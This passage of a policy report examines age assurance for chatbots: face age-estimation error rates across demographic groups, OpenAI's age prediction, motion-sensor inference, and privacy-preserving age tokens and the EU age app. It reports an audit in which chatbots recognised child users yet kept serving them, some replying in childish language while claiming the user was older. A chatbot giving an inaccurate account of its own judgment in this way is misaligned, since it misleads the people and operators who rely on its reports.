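A mark of 18 is useless for keeping out 17-year-olds. A mark of 25 keeps nearly all of them out in the model, at the price of rejecting 96% of 20-year-olds. A mark of 20.1 just meets New York's 15% ceiling for 17-year-olds and still rejects 44% of 20-year-olds. (The stricter ceiling for 14- and 15-year-olds is what pushed the mark up to 20.25 in the earlier example.)

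Measured false acceptance rates for minors are much higher than the model predicts. Regula's algorithm, among the best in the evaluation, accepts 2.4% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, about 18 times the model's figure. The model's bell curve is slightly too narrow, but that explains little of the gap. Its standard deviation of 2.5 years implies a mean error of 2.0 years, while Regula's measured mean error for 18- to 24-year-olds is 2.2. Widening the curve to match raises the model's false acceptance rate from 0.1% to only 0.3%.

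The model leaves out people who consistently look older than they are. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on photographs of the artist Noah Kalina, who has taken a self-portrait every day since 2000. The first six all overestimated his age by around five years, and none of the 33 has a mean error below three years on him. Nobody knows why. Suppose one 17-year-old in ten is like Kalina, with estimates centered five years too high, and the other nine fit the model. Those like him would have a 16% chance of being estimated at 25 or older, and the overall false acceptance rate would be 1.7%, close to what the best algorithms achieve. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows how a minority of unusual faces can account for nearly all the false acceptances. Hanaoka also cautioned in a talk that the errors can be asymmetric.

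This table gives the lowest whole-year pass mark that keeps false acceptance of 17-year-olds below each target on office photos. The gap between model and measurement widens as the target gets stricter.

| | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 21 | 22 | 24 |
| Regula-000 | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| Yoti-003 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| Dermalog-002 | 27 | 28 | 32 |

By the same measurements, Regula-000 would meet all of New York's limits for teenagers with a threshold of 24, and a slightly lower one might be enough. Yoti-003 would meet them safely at 27. These results suggest that the state's limits are achievable with thresholds at or near the customary 25, but they come from good photos, and a certifier will test whole products under other conditions.

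Raising the mark from 25 to 31 cut the share of minors that Yoti-001 let through from 2.9% to 0.3%, but raised the share of adults it stopped from 8.2% to 19.9%. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated these figures as weighted averages across ages. For minors, they assume that 60% of 17-year-olds but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would try to get in, which gives older teenagers most of the weight. For adults, they count every age from 18 to 71 equally.

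A more accurate algorithm reduces that burden only by allowing a lower mark. With a mark of 25, even a perfect estimator would stop everyone aged 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 ages counted, or 13%. Regula-000 stops 12.6%. Yoti-001 stops fewer, 8.2%, only because it mistakes more young people for 25 or older. The share would be higher for chatbots if their users are young. If adult users were spread evenly from 18 to 40, a mark of 25 would stop 30% of them.

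### One pass mark, different people

Error rates differ a good deal by sex and region of birth. Hanaoka and colleagues divide people from 34 countries into twelve groups by sex and six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, Southeast Asia and South Asia. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds in the worst and best groups that several algorithms accepted at an age threshold of 25.

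| Algorithm | Average of 12 groups | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 | 1.9% | 7%, girls born in West Africa | 0%, boys born in Eastern Europe or East Africa |
| Cognitec-000 | 2.7% | 9%, girls born in West Africa | 0%, boys born in Eastern Europe |
| Cyberlink-001 | 4.7% | 12%, girls born in West Africa | 2%, boys born in Eastern Europe or East Asia |
| CVUT-003 (Czech Technical University) | 5.1% | 20%, girls born in West Africa | 0.3%, boys born in Eastern Europe |
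| Dermalog-002 | 15.2% | 31%, girls born in Eastern Europe | 5%, boys born in West Africa |
| Hzailu-001 (Hangzhuo AIlu) | 52.2% | 68%, boys born in South Asia | 34%, boys born in East Asia |

The rates for single groups have margins of error of up to five percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are real. The most extreme case among boys is Neurotechnology's first entry, which accepted 6% of those born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa.

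Most algorithms overestimate girls' ages more often than boys', and several do worst with girls born in Africa. But Dermalog-002 had its highest overestimation rate for East European girls and its lowest for West African boys, so the pattern depends on the product and probably on the faces in its training data. In the first round of tests, every algorithm had a higher mean error for women than for men, but that is no longer true. On office photos of people aged 18 to 30, for example, Viante's algorithm has a mean error of 3.5 years for women and 4.3 for men.

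An acceptable average can hide large differences between groups. With the age threshold set at 25, Cyberlink's first entry accepted 14.9% of 17-year-olds, just under a 15% limit like New York's. Of those 17-year-olds, it accepted 28% of the girls born in East or West Africa and 4% of the boys born in Eastern Europe.

The bell-curve model shows how this happens. Suppose the software's errors have the same spread for two groups, but its estimates are right on average for the first and two years too high for the second. A pass mark of 22 then accepts 3.6% of 17-year-olds in the first group and 15.9% in the second. It also rejects 58% of 21-year-olds in the first group and only 27% in the second. Minors in the second group are therefore less protected, while adults in the first have to scan a passport more often. A service could equalize the rates by setting a separate pass mark for each group,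 but it would have to record each user's sex and ethnicity. That conflicts with data minimization, so the remedy has to come from better training data.

NIST summarizes inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is zero when all groups have the same rate and grows as the differences grow relative to the average, which makes it a poor guide here. Among 17-year-old boys, Idemia-002 has a Gini of 0.75, with rates from 0% to 3%, while Hzailu-001 has a Gini of 0.15, with rates from 34% to 68%. Idemia-002 has the higher Gini even though its rates are lower for every group. The gap in percentage points is a better measure of who is left unprotected.

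By that measure, newer algorithms have mostly narrowed the gap. Cyberlink's second entry came less than five months after its first and cut the rate for West African girls from 28% to 12%. The Czech Technical University cut the rate for East African girls from 46% to 15% in about a year. But Neurotechnology's second entry, which cut the rate for West African boys from 84% to 10%, left the rate for East Asian boys at 37%, and Dermalog's second entry raised the rate for East Asian girls from 14% to 29%. Dermalog's May 2026 entry must be better for its worst-off group, because its rate averages 1.7% over twelve groups, so no group's rate can be above about 20%.

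Mean errors show the same pattern. In April 2025, Hanaoka reported that among people aged 14 to 30, they ranged from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. Biometric Update reports that in May 2026 Innovatrics brought its mean error for East Africans of both sexes below 3.5 years, and that Cognitec reduced its error for East African women. A few months earlier, a new ROC algorithm had achieved the lowest error for South Asian women, 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

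NIST does not report results by skin type. Researchers often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how easily skin burns in the sun. Hanaoka and colleagues reject it because it measures pigmentation poorly, because nobody can read it reliably from a photo taken under unknown light, and because skin tone is only one of many inherited features that a network may use, along with cheekbones, eyelids and lips. Their objections are sound, but country of birth, which they use instead, is a rough substitute. To keep it meaningful, they exclude countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Their figures for West Africans may therefore be a poor guide to how an algorithm performs on a Black teenager born in New York. Vendors do publish results by skin tone, and Yoti (2025) also breaks down its own by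 year of age and gender, but a company's tests of its own product are weaker evidence than NIST's.

### Webcams, glasses and second attempts

Poor photos increase false acceptance, much more for some algorithms than for others. With an age threshold of 25, Yoti-003 accepted 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 on office photos and 19.7% on border photos. For boys, the rate rose from 0.8% to 7.7%. Idemia-002's rates rose only from 0.9% to 1.3% for girls and from 0.2% to 0.5% for boys. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* notes that NIST now also reports mean error by the number of pixels between the pupils, which should help a service decide how sharp a selfie to require. A stricter requirement would improve accuracy without the service keeping any data, but it would shut out some people with old phones.

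In the first round, four of the six algorithms also made larger errors when the same travelers wore glasses, in some cases too high and in others too low. When Patrick Grother, one of the researchers, filmed himself for a minute with a phone, the estimates of his age tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. They also varied when he talked, smiled and frowned, and even when he sat almost still.

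Kalina's self-portraits show the same instability over longer periods. His estimated age typically changed by one to three years from one day's photo to the next, depending on the algorithm, although he kept the same pose. The software's error therefore has one part that is specific to the person and another that changes with every picture, which gives a minor a reason to try again. For example, a 17-year-old whose estimates center on 20 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years would have a 9% chance of passing a threshold of 22 on one attempt and, if attempts are independent, a 38% chance of passing at least once in five. NIST's figures are based on one photo per person, so a service that allows unlimited retries will do worse than those figures.

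### A trial with live users

Evidence from outside NIST's photo archive is thin. The best-known source is Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025. The government commissioned it before banning social media accounts for under-16s. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certifier, ran the trial and tested commercial products on volunteers, including school students. It concluded that age checks could work in Australia without serious technical obstacles, but it advised services to expect errors near the age limit and to offer users there a second method. It also found lower accuracy for non-white users, for older adults, and for girls and women near the limit, which broadly agrees with NIST's findings. Because the certifier earns its income from the industry it was assessing, its favorable overall verdict deserves some caution, while its unfavorable findings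 are more credible.

In June 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported early results in which the face-scanning tools estimated students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases but repeatedly took some 15-year-olds for people in their 20s and 30s. If the errors followed a bell curve, the 85% figure would imply a standard deviation of about one year, and a 15-year-old would have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being estimated at 20 or older. The repeated estimates in the 20s and 30s are therefore incompatible with a bell curve and consistent with the long tail in NIST's data. A higher pass mark would do little to catch a 15-year-old whom the software takes for 30, so the service would need other evidence, such as what the user says in conversation, to notice the mistake.

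## How well can a chatbot infer age from conversations and account history?

Age inference estimates a user's age from clues such as a mention of a chemistry test or a ride home from school. New clues may correct an early mistake, whereas a face scanner that takes a 15-year-old for 30 will probably do so again the next day. Chatbot companies hold more of these clues than most services do, because people write to chatbots in whole sentences, often for months. The best-documented system is OpenAI's for ChatGPT, announced in January 2026. Outsiders know a fair amount about how it works but very little about how often it is wrong.

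### From signals to a score

OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a user talks about, how and when they use the account (including the times of day), and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's January announcement, *Our approach to age prediction*, adds the user's stated age.

No single signal is enough to establish a user's age. Parents and teachers also ask about fractions, and many adults are busiest on weekends. A classifier is a program that learns how much weight to give each signal by training on accounts whose owners' ages the company knows. It combines the signals into a score, usually the probability that the user is a minor.

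OpenAI has not published how its model does this, but a simple classifier with invented numbers illustrates the principle. It starts from the share of minors among all users and adjusts the odds for each signal:

odds after = odds before × (how common the signal is among minors ÷ how common it is among adults)

If one user in ten is a minor, the odds start at 1 to 9.

| Signal, added in turn | Ratio | Odds of being a minor | Probability |
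|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Regular questions about ninth-grade homework | 10 | 10 : 9 | 53% |
| Active mostly after school and on weekends | 3 | 30 : 9 | 77% |
| Stated age of 25 | 1/4 | 7.5 : 9 | 45% |

The company then has to choose a cutoff. This user gets the teenagers' version if the cutoff is 40% and keeps the adult version if it is 50%. Lowering the cutoff catches more minors but also wrongly treats more adults as minors, as raising the pass mark does for face scans.

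Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each age group. Homework questions and after-school hours are not independent. A mother who helps her son with algebra every afternoon produces both signals, and her score rises the longer she does it. More data cancels out random errors but makes this kind of error worse. A trained classifier can correct for some of the overlap, but only if its training data includes enough mothers like her.

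### What happens to the account

ChatGPT's predictions change over time, so an account can move into the teenagers' version after months in the adult one, even if the user initially gave an adult birth date. When the system is unsure, OpenAI's announced policy is to apply the under-18 settings, which amounts to choosing a low cutoff for treating a user as a minor. Since August 2026 those settings have been called ChatGPT for Teens. The main restrictions, described in *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), bar the chatbot from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

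When OpenAI restricts an account, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using the restricted account. An adult can lift the restrictions by verifying their age through Persona, an outside provider, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI says it never sees either one but does receive a date of birth or an age prediction, which is more than the "over 18" it needs to make the decision. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

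This appeal isn't open to everyone. Adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others have to check their settings to see whether they have the option. Early in the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put adults in the teenagers' version and that they thought getting out of it invaded their privacy. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* adds that Roblox, Substack and Reddit also use Persona, so a single provider receives faces and documents from users of several unrelated services.

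### How often OpenAI's system is wrong

Neither of OpenAI's two pages gives an error rate, and the only figure comes from the press. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure mattered because OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, a feature it postponed indefinitely in March 2026. Around 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would give about 12 million of them adult accounts. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

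New York's limits would let through 5.6% of minors if they were spread evenly over ages 13 to 17. A system with an overall rate of 12% could comply only if at least 57% of the minors were 17, since the limit for every younger age is 8% or less. The system may well have improved since then, but to show this OpenAI would need to share figures broken down by age, at least with a certifier.

The other error rate, the share of adults whom the system mistakes for minors, is unknown, but even a small one would affect many people because ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults and the system misjudges 5% of those, it would place 45 million adults in the teenagers' version, along with the 88 million minors it correctly identifies. About one in three accounts there would belong to an adult, and any adult who wanted to leave would have to show Persona their face or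 a document. The 5% is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a system that errs on the side of caution.

An independent test points to the opposite problem. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then used them while posing as a young adolescent. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT never switched any of the accounts to the teenagers' version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged the age.

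That result is compatible with a 12% error rate. Stated age is one of the signals, so an error rate measured across all minors, including those who gave their true age at sign-up, would understate how often the system misses those who lied. Seven days may also be too short for a system that looks at patterns over time, and the testers were imitating children. None of this explains why plainly stating that the user was 13 had no effect. The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigned for New York's chatbot law, and its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates. But the test is simple enough for anyone to repeat, and OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors before publication.

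A chatbot also can't use account age or long-term patterns to infer the age of users who don't log in. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky list OpenAI's ability to detect logged-out teenagers among the things nobody outside the company knows.

### Five chatbots guess their users' ages

The most systematic evidence on judging age from text alone comes from *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 scripted chats, posing as children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, as teenagers and as adults. Some messages stated the age outright ("i am in the 2nd grade"). Others only hinted at it through schoolwork, television shows or, for adults, salary negotiations. The researchers also adapted the children's spelling to their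 age. After each message, they asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. At the end, they requested a short poem about dogs to test whether it would still respond.

When a child stated their age, the chatbots gave an age under 13 in 93% of single-message tests and 99% of longer chats. Hints about age were much less reliable for children than for older users. In the table, an answer is correct if it falls in the right age group: under 13, 13 to 17, or 18 and over.

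| Simulated user | Correct after one hint | Correct in a longer chat |
|---|---|---|
| Age 5 | 50% | 67% |
| Age 7 | 16% | 47% |
| Age 9 | 6% | 47% |
| Age 11 | 3% | 7% |
| Teenager | 78% | 87% |
| Adult | 79% | 99% |

(For children, the last column gives the accuracy after the sixth hint. For teenagers and adults, it is the average over ten hints in one chat.)

Scores for children were low partly because chatbots often declined to guess, especially when the hints suggested a child. The researchers call this "willful ignorance", pointing to chatbots that replied in childish language with emojis while insisting that the user was older. That may be right, but a chatbot could also be following a general instruction not to speculate about young users. Some ages were also hard to tell apart, since an 11-year-old's question about single-celled organisms could easily come from a 13-year-old.

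For an age limit of 18, the audit's scores for children understate accuracy, because a service that mistakes an 11-year-old for a 14-year-old still gives her the minors' version. The scores for teenagers and adults probably overstate it, because the scripted teenagers asked about Advanced Placement exams and varsity soccer, while the adults asked about dinners for a family of four. A high-school senior and a college freshman may be only a few months apart in age and write about much the same things, and the audit did not test that distinction.

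The chatbots' age guesses varied far more than their behavior. All five companies' policies bar children under 13, though Google allows them on accounts that a parent supervises. In 720 chats with simulated children, no chatbot ended the conversation. Two suggested having a trusted adult around, but neither mentioned parental consent.

Google's Gemini 3 model was given written instructions to keep a running estimate of the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of 60 chats where a child stated an age, but only 6 of 72 where a child gave a single hint. In the longer chats, it stopped every simulated child before the fourth age question. This version needed only the current conversation, so a service could run it on logged-out users and keep no data afterwards.

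The audit used only messages that the researchers wrote themselves, because no collection of real children's chats existed. They also stayed logged out, so they did not test the account-level age prediction that OpenAI was about to introduce. They found that a chatbot can often recognize a child in a conversation and still do nothing. Eight months later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers found the same with logged-in accounts.

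Such recognition could have legal consequences. The researchers argue that a child who tells a chatbot her age gives the company "actual knowledge" under COPPA, citing FTC guidance that this can happen when a child announces her age. New York's chatbot law also depends on what the operator actually knows. If a company's records show that a user passed an age check but told the chatbot she was 13, the company would have a hard time arguing that it knew only about the age check. However, no court has ruled on whether a chatbot's reply counts as its operator's knowledge.

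### What other companies disclose

Public information about other companies' systems is even more limited. Biometric Update likens OpenAI's method to the one Google's YouTube already used. Character.AI has announced that it estimates ages internally to keep under-18s away from unsuitable content. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* notes that neither Character.AI nor OpenAI gave further details or said whether the systems also look for children under 13. Anthropic limits its chatbot Claude to adults. In December 2025 it said, without giving an error rate, that its classifiers flag users who say in conversation that they are minors, and that it was working on detecting subtler signs.

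Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s in Australia, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. This count doesn't give an error rate, because it doesn't show how many under-16s remained or how many of the blocked users were older.

### Judging age from the way a hand holds a phone

*A-GE* (Gharib, Cascone and Zizi, 2026) describes software that tries to infer age from a phone's motion sensors, without reading anything the user writes. The sensors register tiny movements of the hand. The software records a few seconds of motion during ordinary use, discards recordings in which the phone was lying still or shaking hard, and calculates statistics such as how much the signal varies and at what frequencies. A classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the user is above the age limit. All of this happens on the phone, and the service receives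 only the result.

The software was trained on 273 people and tested on 359 others, of whom 83 were under 18. With an age limit of 16, it classified 89.0% of people correctly from one five-second recording and 93.8% with the best set-up tested. Those percentages fit a test group of 146 people, half of them under 16, with 130 and 137 classified correctly, so the improvement would be only seven people. Picking the best of many set-ups on the same test group also inflates the result. The best figure was 91.6% for a limit of 18 and 82.9% for a limit of 21.

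In a breakdown by sex at an age limit of 16, the software wrongly accepted 5 of 64 under-16s (8%). Among people 16 or older, it wrongly rejected 3 of 32 males and 8 of 32 females, a difference that may be due to chance because the groups are so small. The test group included children as young as four, and the paper doesn't give results for each year of age, so nobody can compare the software with New York's ceilings. The paper's three authors all work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the software.

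Motion sensing minimizes data more like a face scan than like reading conversations, because the recording is no longer needed after a few seconds. However, Gharib and colleagues could also infer a person's sex from the same recordings with 73% accuracy, so the method protects privacy only as long as the recordings stay on the phone. If they stay there, the service has to trust the phone, and the researchers assume that nobody tampers with it. A teenager who could feed the software an adult's recording would pass as an adult.

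### Does inference minimize data?

The advantage of inferring age is that users whom the system judges correctly don't have to go through an age check, show a passport or deal with an outside provider. The company uses only conversations that it already keeps so that users can return to them. OpenAI also trains its models on those conversations by default, including teenagers' conversations, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If OpenAI stopped predicting age, it would probably still hold almost as much data.

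Opponents object that someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a divorce did not share that conversation as evidence of their age, and that using it to estimate age is a new use that produces new personal information about them. Age prediction also covers far more people than a selfie check done on request, because it runs on the accounts of adults who never wanted adult features. Gharib and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, add that inferring age from behavior encourages companies to build lasting profiles of users.

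OpenAI's opt-out process supports the opponents' argument. A user who doesn't want ChatGPT to predict their age can verify it through Persona, where that option is available, or email the company to object. The dependable way to stop the analysis of their conversations is therefore to submit an image of their face or passport. The same applies to every adult the system mistakes for a minor, so for some users inference only delays the collection of sensitive evidence.

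How far age inference conflicts with data minimization depends largely on whether the company would keep the conversations anyway. If a chatbot already saves a history that users value, inference adds little new storage, and the objection is mainly to using the conversations to estimate age. A service that deletes chats after each session would have to start keeping them to infer age over months, which would make inference one of the most data-intensive methods available. The audit's running estimate within a single chat avoids the extra storage but misses children who give few hints about their age.

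### After which attempt should the data go?

New York's deletion clause suits a face scan, which ends when the software returns an age estimate. Inference from conversations and account history has no such endpoint, because each new prediction is arguably another attempt to determine age.

The clause probably doesn't cover chat history, and it would be unworkable if it did. The operator would have to delete conversations after every age prediction, so users would lose their history. It could also use the conversations only to determine age, so the chatbot wouldn't be allowed to reply to them. But if the clause doesn't cover conversations, the strictest deletion duty applies to selfies, while the operator may keep months of messages about health and family and use them repeatedly to estimate age. The rule would also give companies a reason to choose inference over face scans, regardless of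 which was more accurate.

One compromise is to keep the score and discard the messages. In the simple classifier above, tomorrow's odds depend only on today's odds and tomorrow's signals, so a single stored number could replace the whole history. The service would have to keep that number between predictions, however. Suppose a user drops one weak hint a day, each 1.3 times as common among minors as among adults. If the service carries the odds forward, its estimated probability that she is a minor rises from 10% to 60% in ten days. If it erases the score after every prediction, the estimate never exceeds 13%. In the audit, chatbots also did better with more hints, recognizing 19% of children after one hint and 42% after six.

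OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. This rule would fit a one-time deletion duty much better, because OpenAI no longer needs to infer the user's age after the Persona check. But it also means OpenAI would not notice if the verified adult passed the account on to a 14-year-old.

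## How do tokens, wallets and device signals keep identity from the service?

A chatbot company can avoid holding passport scans by never receiving them. OpenAI partly achieves this by sending users to Persona, but Persona then sees the selfie or passport and knows which service asked for it. Rescorla and colleagues point out that no technical barrier stops a provider and a service from matching a person's identity with what that person does on the site. A provider may also serve many sites. In US states that mandate age checks, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify, according to a measurement cited in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026).

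One way to prevent this is to separate the age check from the visit. Someone checks the user's age once, and the user's device stores the result. When the user later visits, the service receives only a yes or an age bracket, and whoever did the check is not involved. The stored result can be an age token, a credential in a digital wallet, or an age setting in the phone's operating system. These differ considerably in what they reveal and how far the service can trust them.

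### Age tokens and the double-blind check

An age token is a small signed message containing only the claim that its holder meets an age threshold. In a double-blind arrangement, the issuer doesn't learn where the holder uses the token, and the service doesn't learn who the holder is. The issuer signs the token with a private key that it keeps secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

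Suppose the 22-year-old who wants a chatbot's adult features uses her bank as the issuer.

1. **Issue.** She logs in to the bank, which already knows her birth date. The bank signs a message containing "over 18", a serial number and an expiry date.
2. **Storage.** Her phone stores the signed message.
3. **Presentation.** When she asks for the adult features, the chatbot company requests proof of age and lists the issuers it accepts. Her phone sends the token.
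4. **Signature check.** The company checks the signature with the bank's public key. It already has that key, so it doesn't need to contact the bank.

The serial number lets a service refuse a token it has already accepted. Without it, every adult's token would be identical, and one adult could post a copy online for any teenager to use. To check for reuse, the service has to keep a list of used serial numbers until the tokens expire.

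However, a serial number can also identify the holder. If her phone sends the same token on Monday and Friday, the company knows that the same person visited twice. If a gambling site also received it, the two companies can compare lists and find that they share a customer. If either shows the number to the bank, the bank can supply her name.

Single-use batches solve part of this problem. The bank signs, say, 30 tokens with unrelated serial numbers, and her phone uses each one once. Services that compare lists find no serial numbers in common, which Lueks and colleagues call verifier unlinkability. But the bank has seen all 30 numbers, so it can still identify her from any of them if a service hands over its list. Preventing that requires issuer unlinkability, which batches alone do not provide.

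A blind signature lets the issuer sign a number without seeing it. The cryptographer David Chaum devised the technique for digital payments. In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature system, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power *e*, then to the power *d*, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* ("mod *n*") gives back the original number.

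- The phone picks a random token number *m* and a random blinding number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ mod *n*.
- The issuer checks the user's age and raises what it received to the power *d*. The result equals *m*ᵈ × *r* mod *n*.
- The phone divides by *r*, which leaves *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.
- The service raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the result is *m*.

A toy key with *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 shows the steps. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and the phone first scrambles the token number. With token number *m* = 5 and blinding number *r* = 2, the phone sends 5 × 8 = 40, which is 7 mod 33. The issuer returns 7⁷, which is 28 mod 33, and the phone divides by 2 to get 14. The service then calculates 14³ = 2,744, which is 5 mod 33. This matches the token number, so the signature is valid. The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the service saw 5 and 14.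 Even if they share these numbers, the issuer cannot tell that the 7 belonged to this token, because other tokens could have produced it. For example, a token number of 2 with a blinding number of 26 also gives 7.

The issuer of a blind-signed token cannot read what it signs, so it cannot write "over 18" into the token, and the signing key has to indicate this instead. A bank could use one key only for customers over 18 and publish what that key means. Porcelli uses blind-signed tokens in this way to prove that a visitor is human, and the same method works for age. This method builds on Privacy Pass, a published standard that Cloudflare and Apple already use for other purposes.

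Porcelli also explains how a dishonest issuer might get around the blinding. It could sign each customer's tokens with a different key, so that the key identified the customer. The phone can prevent this by accepting only the key in a public list. The issuer could also compare the times of token issuance and visits, since a token issued seconds before a visit probably belongs to that visitor. The phone should therefore collect its tokens well in advance.

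A dishonest service is harder to deal with, because it could spend a token it has just received at another service, and could presumably sell such tokens to minors. Binding each token to one service would prevent this, but the phone would then have to fetch a new token on the first visit to each service, and the issuer would learn when that visit happened. Porcelli accepts the risk of resale and has phones collect tokens in advance by default. Binding tokens to one service might be better for age checks, where the buyers would be minors.

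The table shows what each party learns about the 22-year-old if all connections are encrypted.

| | Reusable token | Single-use batch | Blind-signed, single-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | She is over 18; who issued the token; which visits were hers | She is over 18; who issued the token | She is over 18; who issued the token |
| Several services together | They have the same visitor | Nothing more | Nothing more |
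| Issuer | Who she is and when she collected tokens | The same | The same |
| Issuer and service together | Her name and her visits | Her name and her visits | At most a guess from timing |
| Eavesdropper | Which network addresses contacted the issuer and the service, and when | The same | The same |

With blind-signed tokens, the service still has to remember which tokens it has accepted. But the tokens are random numbers that even the issuer cannot trace, and if the issuer changes its key regularly, such as every month, the old tokens expire and the service can delete its list.

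### Wallet credentials and selective disclosure

Like an identity card, a credential in a digital wallet usually contains several facts about its holder. The European Commission's *Commission sets out a common approach for EU-wide Age Verification technologies* (2026) notes that EU law requires every Member State to offer residents at least one free European Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet that sent the whole credential to a chatbot company would protect privacy no better than a passport scan. Selective disclosure lets the holder reveal one fact and hide the rest.

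The usual method relies on a hash function, which anyone can use to turn text into a short fingerprint that can't be turned back into the text. The issuer hashes each fact in the credential together with its own long random value, called a salt, and signs the list of hashes. The phone stores the facts, the salts and the signed list.

To prove that the 22-year-old is an adult, her phone sends the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and the salt for that fact. The service hashes the fact with its salt, looks for the result in the list, and checks the issuer's signature on the list. It also receives the hashes of her name and birth date but can do nothing with them, because it doesn't have their salts. If the hashes were unsalted, the service could hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century in an instant and see which one matched her birthday. The phone also signs a fresh message with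 its own key, which shows that the credential has not been copied from another device.

The service learns little from what it receives, but the signed list and the phone's key are the same at every visit, so a service can use them to link visits, as it could with the serial number on a reusable token. The solution is again to issue many copies, each with new salts and a new device key, and to use each copy once. As with tokens, this stops services from linking visits but doesn't stop an issuer that cooperates with a service from doing so. Lueks and colleagues say that the EU's wallet framework requires selective disclosure and both kinds of unlinkability, so single-use copies don't meet its requirements. Zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only whether the user meets the age threshold, could meet them.

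### The EU age verification app

The EU's age verification app is a wallet that holds only proof of age. An issuer, which the EU calls a provider of "proof of age attestations", checks the user's age from a national electronic ID, a passport or an identity card and sends the app a batch of signed attestations. A service asks the app for proof that the user is over a threshold such as 15 or 18, and checks that the issuer is on a list of trusted providers, which the Commission has promised to set up. National governments adapt and distribute the app.

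From December 24, 2026, a service must register before it can request identity data directly from an EU wallet. Porcelli reports that the age app's specification exempts services that only check age, so a chatbot company could accept the app's proofs without registering in Europe. The app can use each attestation only once if it sends it in the plain format with hashes. The specification's preferred method is zero-knowledge proofs, which the app can safely use more than once.

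In the plain format, the parties learn the following:

- The **service** learns that the user is over the threshold and which provider vouched for that.
- The **issuer** learns the user's age, and probably their identity, at enrollment. It does not learn where the user goes afterwards, but it has seen every attestation and could recognize one that a service showed it.
- An **eavesdropper** learns which network addresses contacted which service.

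The Commission says that the app "guarantees full anonymity" and reveals nothing about the user to the attestation provider except that they are over a certain age. The claim about the provider is hard to reconcile with an enrollment in which the provider checks a passport, and anonymity toward the service depends on the issuer not cooperating with the service.

National rollout has been slower than development. PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* (2026) reports that the Commission hired Scytales and T-Systems to write the software, published a blueprint in July 2025 and declared the app feature-ready on April 15, 2026. Two weeks later it adopted a recommendation urging every Member State to make age verification available by December 31. The recommendation is not binding, and each government has to fit the app to its own electronic ID system.

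Governments can offer the app on its own or build it into their wallets. They may also develop their own versions, but the Commission wants them to start from its blueprint so that a proof issued in one country works in another, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission advocates consistent European approach to age verification*. Age limits will still differ. The recommendation defines a minor as anyone under 18, while the age used in individual countries ranges from 13 to 18, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*. An app that can prove several age thresholds is therefore more useful than one that proves only adulthood. At the end of October, with two months to go, Porcelli still described the app as a published specification whose rollout the Commission was urging.

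American law leaves room for similar credentials. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) examined the 25 state laws that require age checks for pornography and found that 13 explicitly accept digital IDs. Eighteen bar websites from keeping personal information after the check, and another five bar them from keeping it at any time. A site that receives only a signed "over 18" can easily obey these rules. In New York, such a credential could probably also serve as the method that keeps a chatbot's users anonymous to its operator, once a certifier had approved it.

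### Age signals from the operating system

California has taken a different route, in which neither the user nor the service handles a credential. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 as AB 1043 and amended in September 2026 by AB 1856, takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the text. When someone sets up an account on a new phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the birth date or age of the device's main user. It then passes apps an age signal that places the user in one of four brackets:

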